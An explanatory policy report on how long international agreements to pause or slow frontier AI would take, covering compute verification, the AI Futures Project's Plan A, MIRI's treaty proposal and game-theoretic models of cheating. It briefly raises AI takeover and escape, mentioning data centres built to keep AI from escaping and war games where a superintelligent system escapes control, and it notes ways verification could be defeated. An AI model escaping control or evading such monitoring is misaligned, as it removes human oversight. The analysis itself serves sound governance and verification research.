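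| Danger arrives | Latest start, 60 months | Latest start, 42 months | Latest start, 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2022 | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
| Mid-2028 | Mid-2023 | End of 2024 | Mid-2026 |
| Mid-2032 | Mid-2027 | End of 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| Mid-2050 | Mid-2045 | End of 2046 | Mid-2048 |

If the danger arrives in 2027 or 2028, every deadline in the table for starting talks has already passed. If it arrives in 2032, governments would have to start talks by mid-2027 with the slowest method, but could wait until 2030 with the fastest.

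The assumed stages are somewhat shorter than the historical medians of 2.8 years for talks and 1.8 years for entry into force. They also leave out the wait before talks open, which was usually the longest part. The dates in the table are therefore deadlines for starting serious negotiations, and governments would have to begin persuading one another earlier.

A government that plans around a median date accepts a 50% chance of being late. The August 2025 Metaculus forecast gave a 25% chance of general AI before late November 2027. With a 24-month plan, a government that wanted a 75% chance of being ready would have had to start in November 2025, rather than in July 2030, the start date based on the median.

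An agreement meant to prevent a dangerous system from being built must also be working before the developer starts training it. Outsiders may not know how soon that will be. The Indian Express reports that between July and October 2026, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released by the time of METR's report. Officials who judged AI progress by released products would have been months behind.

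### Which lead times can governments shorten?

Ratification is the easiest step to shorten. An American president can make a political commitment to China without asking the Senate, and both governments can start keeping it the same day, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. A commitment made in early 2027 might last only until January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. That might be long enough if the danger arrives in 2028, but not if it arrives in 2032. Governments could start with an executive commitment while they negotiate and ratify a more durable treaty.

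Governments could also shorten the talks by agreeing on a few things at a time. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo compares this to cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Their staffs stayed in constant contact about plans and supplies, although the two countries didn't trust each other and Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. Hundreds of American and Chinese officials could likewise work out AI rules together as problems arose, instead of waiting for one comprehensive treaty. But Soviet leaders already knew the danger was real because Germany had invaded their country, while American and Chinese leaders are not yet convinced of the danger from AI.

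One country can also act before any talks. Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate its own developers and then invite China to match the rules. For example, it could require companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and development. He argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress. If he is wrong, the United States would lose some of its lead, so Congress might be reluctant to keep the rules for long unless China matched them.

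Money and drafting can't create the political will to accept limits. Engineers might design a monitoring device in months, but testing would take more time because each government would want its own experts to try to break the device before relying on it for national security.

### How long would verification take to build?

In his talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) assessed the parts of a verification system that he and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had proposed. Some parts could start quickly. Large AI data centres are easy to find, because one advanced chip uses about as much electricity as an average home and a data centre may contain 50,000 chips. New chips are also easy to count, since Scher estimates that only about three factories make the essential component. Small clusters are harder to track, and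 a government could fail to report some of them. The proposed rules would cover any cluster equivalent to eight Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $200,000 to $300,000.

It is much harder to check what the chips are doing. Scher calls this early-stage research and describes three approaches:

- The chips could report their own work. But current chips are not secure enough against a state that owns them and wants to alter the reports, so this may have to wait for new ones.
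- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. Large training runs need groups to exchange a lot of data, while answering users' questions needs very little. The method would fail if developers learned to train models over slow connections.
- A developer could record its work so that inspectors could repeat a random sample. If 2% of the recorded pieces were false, repeating 100 of them would expose at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%. This would not reveal work on chips that the developer had hidden.

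Scher's proposed treaty would also ban some AI research, and he considers that ban especially hard to verify.

Rodriguez and Cox, writing for the AI Futures Project, estimate that about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The initial verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these figures are roughly right, money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But they don't show how soon the hardware could withstand a determined state's attempts to defeat it.

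The 18 months allowed for building verification in the example are therefore an assumption, not an engineering estimate. Because verification is built during the talks, it could take up to six months longer without delaying the plan. If it took four years, the plan would take 48 months instead of 24. To be ready for danger in mid-2032, governments would then have to begin by mid-2028 instead of mid-2030.

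This is a good reason to begin the research before anyone agrees on a treaty. Engineers don't need to know a treaty's final limits to test whether a device can tell training from ordinary use. If research shows that a method doesn't work, diplomats can avoid writing a treaty that depends on it.

### Acting early or waiting to learn

Early rules may be wrong because governments don't yet know which systems and uses will be dangerous, which is the first half of Collingridge's dilemma. A limit on the computing power used for training could also become outdated quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of 3⁵ = 243 over a 60-month process. If diplomats set the limit when talks opened, then by the time it took effect developers could comply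 with it and still train models that would have needed 243 times as much computing power at the start.

Bad rules can also be hard to remove. Companies may build their businesses around them, and inspectors may resist giving up their powers. A limit that is too strict could delay useful medicines, while one that is too lax could make governments feel safe when they aren't.

But a government that waits to learn more may lose the chance to act. Suppose it values the rules it could write now at 60 and the better ones it could write in two years at 80. Let *p* be the chance that agreement will no longer be possible by then. Ignoring any harm in the meantime, it should wait only if

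80 × (1 − *p*) > 60, which means *p* < 25%.

If it could adopt rules now and improve them later at a loss of 5, acting now would be worth 75, and waiting would be better only if *p* was below 6.25%. If the early rules did more harm than good and nobody could change them, it should wait whatever the value of *p*. The ability to revise the rules therefore matters more than getting them right the first time. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening limits without a new treaty is a useful model.

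Governments could lose the chance to agree if one state pulls far ahead and sees nothing to gain from restraint, or if dangerous knowledge spreads. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the method and perhaps the model's weights. A government also might not know when its time was running out. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where the driver knows that the edge is getting closer but not where it is.

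On these arguments, the right time to begin depends on the measure. Governments have good reason to start verification research, incident reporting and whistleblower protection now, because these measures would be useful under many possible treaties and are easy to change. Permanent bans and precise limits need better evidence. If the danger could arrive within a year or two, a limit that expires unless governments renew it would be a reasonable compromise.

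### If the danger is decades away

Sceptics have good reasons to doubt the shortest timelines. Forecasts change a great deal from year to year. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Within a year, the group had reversed most of that change. Even in August 2026, Lifland placed his own estimates later than the model's, partly because the model might contain unknown errors. Trends in software or mathematics also may not extend to work that requires physical experiments.

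*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of its experts' forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies expect when they warn of imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a government that relied on a single expert would still face uncertainty.

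However, experts have recently tended to underestimate AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with actual progress over 18 months. He found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

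The panel may have underestimated how quickly AI would advance in mathematics. Its median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions. On 20 November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic published a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had produced with Claude. According to Inc. Russia, the proof passed several independent technical checks, but the institute that awards the prize has not yet accepted it. Even if the proof is correct, it doesn't show that the panel is equally wrong about the rest of the economy, because computers can check mathematics more easily than most other work.

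Someone whose median estimate for the danger is around 2050 should still support some preparation now, because they may also see a significant chance of it coming much earlier. Suppose they see a 10% chance of a catastrophe in the next few years that a working agreement would prevent, and that a $1 billion research programme would raise the chance of having such an agreement in time by 10 percentage points. The programme would then have a 1% chance of preventing the catastrophe, and would be worth its cost if the catastrophe did more than $100 billion of damage, which is less than 0.1% of a year's world output. If the chance of an early catastrophe were only 1%, the threshold would be $1 trillion, which is still small compared with the disasters that Bostrom has in mind.

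A sceptic could reasonably reject even this argument. If AI spreads slowly and never crosses a sharp threshold, there is no single date to count back from, and officials might do more good by enforcing existing laws. Work on a treaty also takes up diplomats' attention and may let large companies shape rules against their competitors. These objections are much weaker against verification research, which commits nobody to a treaty. Someone who expects advanced AI to be far off could therefore support the research now and wait to decide on binding limits until the evidence is clearer.

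## Could an agreement slow AI for long enough?

Governments that cannot negotiate faster could try to slow AI down instead. They would still need an agreement, and it would have to last until researchers had made advanced AI safe, which could take years or decades. Two groups have proposed detailed agreements. The AI Futures Project's proposal would let AI advance slowly under joint supervision, while the proposal from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would stop it from advancing towards superintelligence.

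### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a future in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this course Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In Axios' *First look* (2026), its co-author Thomas Larsen says the aim is to spread development over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* explain how it would work:

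1. In 2029 the two governments agree to avoid a race to superintelligence. They declare their computing power and temporarily stop all new training runs.
2. They take joint control of the supply of new chips. They find existing chips by locating large data centres and following sales records, which the AI Futures Project expects to reveal about 98.5% of them.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can see what the other is doing.
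4. Companies start training again under a ceiling on how capable their models may be, which both countries raise together. Companies publish their training methods but not their models' weights.
5. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts, both countries pause. They set huge numbers of these AIs, in data centres designed to prevent escape, to work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend.
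6. In 2040, if that work has succeeded, development resumes and soon leads to superintelligence.

If the work has not succeeded, the pause can continue indefinitely. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo adds that the deal would start with two countries but have to grow to include every country with a major AI programme or an important part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would check the results. Data centres that serve customers would not have to reveal what those customers were doing.

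Plan A lets countries keep building data centres, which would make a new race faster if the deal collapsed. Each country would therefore build its new data centres where its rival could easily destroy them, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending them coded messages. The AI Futures Project calls this "mutually assured compute destruction".

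### Limits on training and research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement. States would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations (FLOP), and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission, and people could keep using existing AI. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed limit.

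Under the agreement, nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s, together worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. Scher used a limit of eight in his talk. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a common number format. At half that speed, 16 of them would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A hidden cluster just below the limit would therefore achieve little, unless better algorithms let its owner do more with less computing power.

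For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, because research leaves far fewer physical traces than a data centre.

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other states. Scher and colleagues want every country to join. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that another developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years if only the two countries paused. Members could use AI infrastructure for permitted purposes, while states that refused to join might face sanctions. Members could also disrupt a dangerous project if necessary.

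The AI Futures Project considers a full halt a serious alternative but thinks it could plausibly collapse within about a decade. It would rather use the time to develop AI that can help with safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI, so even supervised development is too dangerous. The choice between the plans depends largely on how long a deal would last and how much expert-level AI would help with safety research.

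### Checking what the chips are doing

Both plans depend on whether inspectors can see how a rival uses its chips. According to the United Nations scientific brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), it is already possible or soon will be to verify how much computing power a developer has, roughly where it is, and how much of it goes to training.

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds detail to the method Scher described, in which inspectors repeat a random sample of a developer's recorded work. Devices on the network cables would record the data passing between computers. The operator would commit to these records before learning which ones inspectors would check, so it could not alter them afterwards. Inspectors would repeat the sampled work on computers with no outside connection, so they could not carry away the model. These checks could show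 whether chips were training a model or using one to answer questions, and whether they ran only approved models.

Nobody has yet shown that such a system could withstand a determined state, but parts of it have other uses. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has promised a prototype that would mark each output so that others could prove which model weights produced it. A developer could use the same technique to check whether an intruder had tampered with its model. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare.

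Chip smuggling could prevent a deal even if both sides wanted one. 80,000 Hours reports Kokotajlo's worry that the Chinese government may not know where all the chips in China are. If so, it could honestly declare every chip it knew of, and the United States would still suspect a secret project. Kokotajlo favors either enforcing American export controls properly or repealing them.

### How long a country has to respond

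Even good inspectors need time to catch a cheat. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how much time a leading country would have if its rival secretly broke a pause. The rival, or follower, starts six months behind. It advances through its own research at speed *a*, and by copying the leader it closes a share *δ* of the remaining gap *G* each month. If the leader halts and these rates stay constant, the follower catches up in

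*T* = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ* months.

Copying slows down as the follower runs out of things to copy, so catching up takes longer than six months. If copying supplies about 80% of the follower's progress at first, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, and closes about 70% of the gap in the first six.

If both countries paused but kept installing chips, a follower that cheated could catch up faster the longer the pause had lasted. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that this doubles the speed of research every year. On these assumptions, a follower that started cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.61 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.74 months. After those two years, the gap between the countries would look the same as on the first day, but the response window would have shrunk by more than half.

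A shorter window requires more monitoring. In Gan's main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2. If its rival catches it in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1. Cheating does not pay if the chance *q* of timely detection satisfies

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1 × *q* ≤ 2.5, which means *q* ≥ 32%.

If monitors would detect a secret programme at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of detecting it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). To reach 32%, *mw* must be at least 0.383. But each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating, so it will not spend more than that on monitoring. Gan sets the cost at 27*m*, so *m* cannot exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The window must therefore be at least

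0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months.

The follower's catch-up time falls below this at month 18.9. After that, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating would cost more than cooperation is worth. The date changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
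| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

The calculation stops at 31.8 months because a cheat would by then no longer have time to catch up before the leader restarted at the end of the 36-month pause Gan considers. It does not show cooperation failing at that point. Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without helping a cheat. Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the window that cooperation needs to 13.79 months, more than the 12 available on the first day.

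These are illustrative assumptions, not estimates of how long a treaty would last. Gan says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. The main example also uses much lower risks than the AI Futures Project does. When Gan instead assumes an 80% chance that a race causes a catastrophe, cooperation works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before then, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, so its threat to restart does not deter cheating. Gan also assumes that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking a paused leader, although in his simulation the leader still reaches the final level of AI first.

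Deterring a rational government is also easier than stopping one that cheats anyway. At the minimum level of monitoring, 68% of secret attempts would succeed. Cutting that share to 10% at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for.

### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. Gan also tested a 72-month pause, assuming slower AI development. Cooperation still lasted only until month 19.1, or month 27.8 with shared safety research.

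But Gan's timeline depends on computing power, which quadruples every year in his model. In Plan A, countries limit that growth to about 1.3-fold to twofold a year after 2034. By month 18.9 of Gan's main example, computing power has grown about ninefold. The same growth would take about 4.7 years at 1.6-fold a year, near the middle of Plan A's range, so cooperation could last for nearly the whole pause. At twofold a year, it would take just over three years.

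Other features of Plan A would shorten the window. The two countries become more alike under the plan because companies publish their methods and China gains computing power. In Gan's model, a follower that was six months behind but had as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even at the start of the pause. Plan A also pauses at a much higher level of capability than Gan's example. Whether five years is feasible therefore depends on terms that negotiators could set, above all the growth of computing power and the cost of monitoring.

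A shorter pause could still help. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month mutual pause with safety research cuts the chance of a global catastrophe from 80% to 27%, and a 24-month pause cuts it to 7%. This assumes the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI. If it can't, the chance after a 24-month pause is still 79%, because the follower goes on to develop dangerous AI with weaker safety research. A two-year pause may therefore achieve little unless both countries use it to make their systems safe.

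### How would the agreement end?

Ending a pause too early would waste the effort, but never ending it would give up the benefits of advanced AI. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined arms control and environmental treaties and found little guidance on when to end a pause, because none of the treaties sets particular conditions for ending the treaty as a whole. Their exit terms mainly cover individual states that want to leave.

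Governments could set a fixed date for the limits to end, which is easy to verify. But developers might prepare to race as soon as the limits lifted, and the date would give them a clear occasion to lobby against renewal. A council of experts could instead decide when AI had become safe enough, but governments might disagree with its judgement or resent giving it that power. They could ask the council a narrower question, such as whether researchers had solved a list of specific safety problems. Companies would then have a reason to satisfy the wording of the list without making AI any safer.

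Finke recommends combining these methods. The limits would apply for a fixed period, and a new organisation, founded at the start, would set the conditions for relaxing them afterwards. A state could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after giving four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest-built frontier data centre took that long. If a country outside the agreement started building one, members could leave in time to stay ahead.

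A fixed end date would also make cheating less attractive late in a pause. In Gan's main example, a cheat at month 18.9 needs 6.89 months to catch up. If the pause were due to end at month 24, the leader would restart before the cheat caught up. Governments could agree to a two-year pause on this basis, but extending it would be harder, because by month 24 the catch-up time would have fallen to 5.74 months, too short for cooperation to be worthwhile at the same monitoring cost.

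### Cheating and a faster race

The AI Futures Project expects some cheating. It assumes a country might hide 1.5% of chips from inspectors, but calculates that a project using them would need more than a decade to become dangerous. A commenter on the group's announcement objected that researchers might discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Plan A would try to slow such research but would still let researchers publish their ideas. Scher and colleagues' research ban would address this danger more directly but would place greater limits on scientific freedom.

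A more serious problem is that if Plan A collapsed, AI would then advance much faster than it would have without the deal. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, calculates from the plan's own figures that computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be 5² = 25 times faster in 2033 and 5⁴ = 625 times faster in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks in 2033 or 14 hours in 2040.

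Mutually assured compute destruction is meant to prevent this, but Davidson doubts that governments would carry it out. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres, but it would expect to lose its own in return, along with the factories and robots that by then made up most of its economy. The United States might also have already copied its best model elsewhere. The fear of retaliation that stops nuclear powers from attacking one another could, in Plan A, stop China from punishing a violation.

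Larsen accepts that building so many data centres makes sense only if rapid growth brings large benefits and both verification and destruction work reliably. Davidson would start by freezing the construction of chip factories and data centres, and let AI improve slowly through better software. In Gan's model, this would also keep the window from shrinking, because it shrinks only as computing power grows. But a secret project could steal better software more easily than it could obtain chips, and large models whose reasoning people can read may be safer than small ones built with new methods. Forethought still prefers to start with the freeze, because governments could lift it later but would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had already built.

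### Lost benefits

A slowdown would delay medicines and other inventions that might save many lives. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to cut it by more than about 7.5 points.

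Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10%. Someone who agreed could support a ten-year delay on these terms if it removed most of the risk, but someone who put the risk at 1% could not. The levels of risk needed to justify a delay would be much lower if superintelligence saved fewer lives or took longer to save them.

The benefits lost under Plan A might be smaller than the word "slowdown" suggests. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles each year in the mid-2030s, and only 8% of Americans still have paid work. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argues that this is faster change than most opponents of a slowdown imagine. He concedes that if AI is on track to produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong and the plan hardly matters. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread over decades, would therefore have little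 reason to support the plan.

### Who would gain power?

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement could help authoritarian governments. Two states would decide which research the rest of the world may do, and their police and intelligence services would search for hidden chips. A government could use these powers against critics or commercial rivals. Scher and colleagues think the present course is more dangerous, because whoever controls advanced AI could use it for surveillance and repression.

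Plan A would spread power more widely, because many companies in many countries would reach the same level of AI capability and outsiders could see what values developers trained into their models. Davidson objects that the plan would strengthen China, which is now well behind. If the deal then collapsed, China might win the race and its leader might become a global dictator. Davidson still thinks Plan A would reduce the risk of AI taking over by much more than it would increase the risk of such a dictatorship. Kokotajlo replies to American security officials that a race also endangers democracy at home, since a president or chief executive who controlled superintelligence might no longer need anyone's consent.

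### Finding the political will

Scher and colleagues say the political will for their agreement does not exist. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that its proposal, or something like it, will happen, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. He thinks China's leaders have little reason to sign while they believe time is on their side, but might change their minds if they concluded they could not catch up. American leaders may take the danger more seriously but feel less need for a deal because they are ahead. The AI Futures Project also expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies, which have the most power to lose.

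Governments might change their minds quickly in an emergency. Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games, in which players act out the decisions of governments and companies. In these games, the United States and China often agree to shut AI down, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent system has escaped control. The players risk nothing, so the games are weak evidence of what real leaders would do.

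Plan A's timetable may also be too slow. It begins with a deal in 2029, but in July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that there was an even chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher up to 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. If they are right, governments would have to stop large training runs before the best monitoring equipment was ready, and rely at first on cruder checks, such as inspecting data centres and limiting the connections between chips. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin that work before agreeing to slow down.
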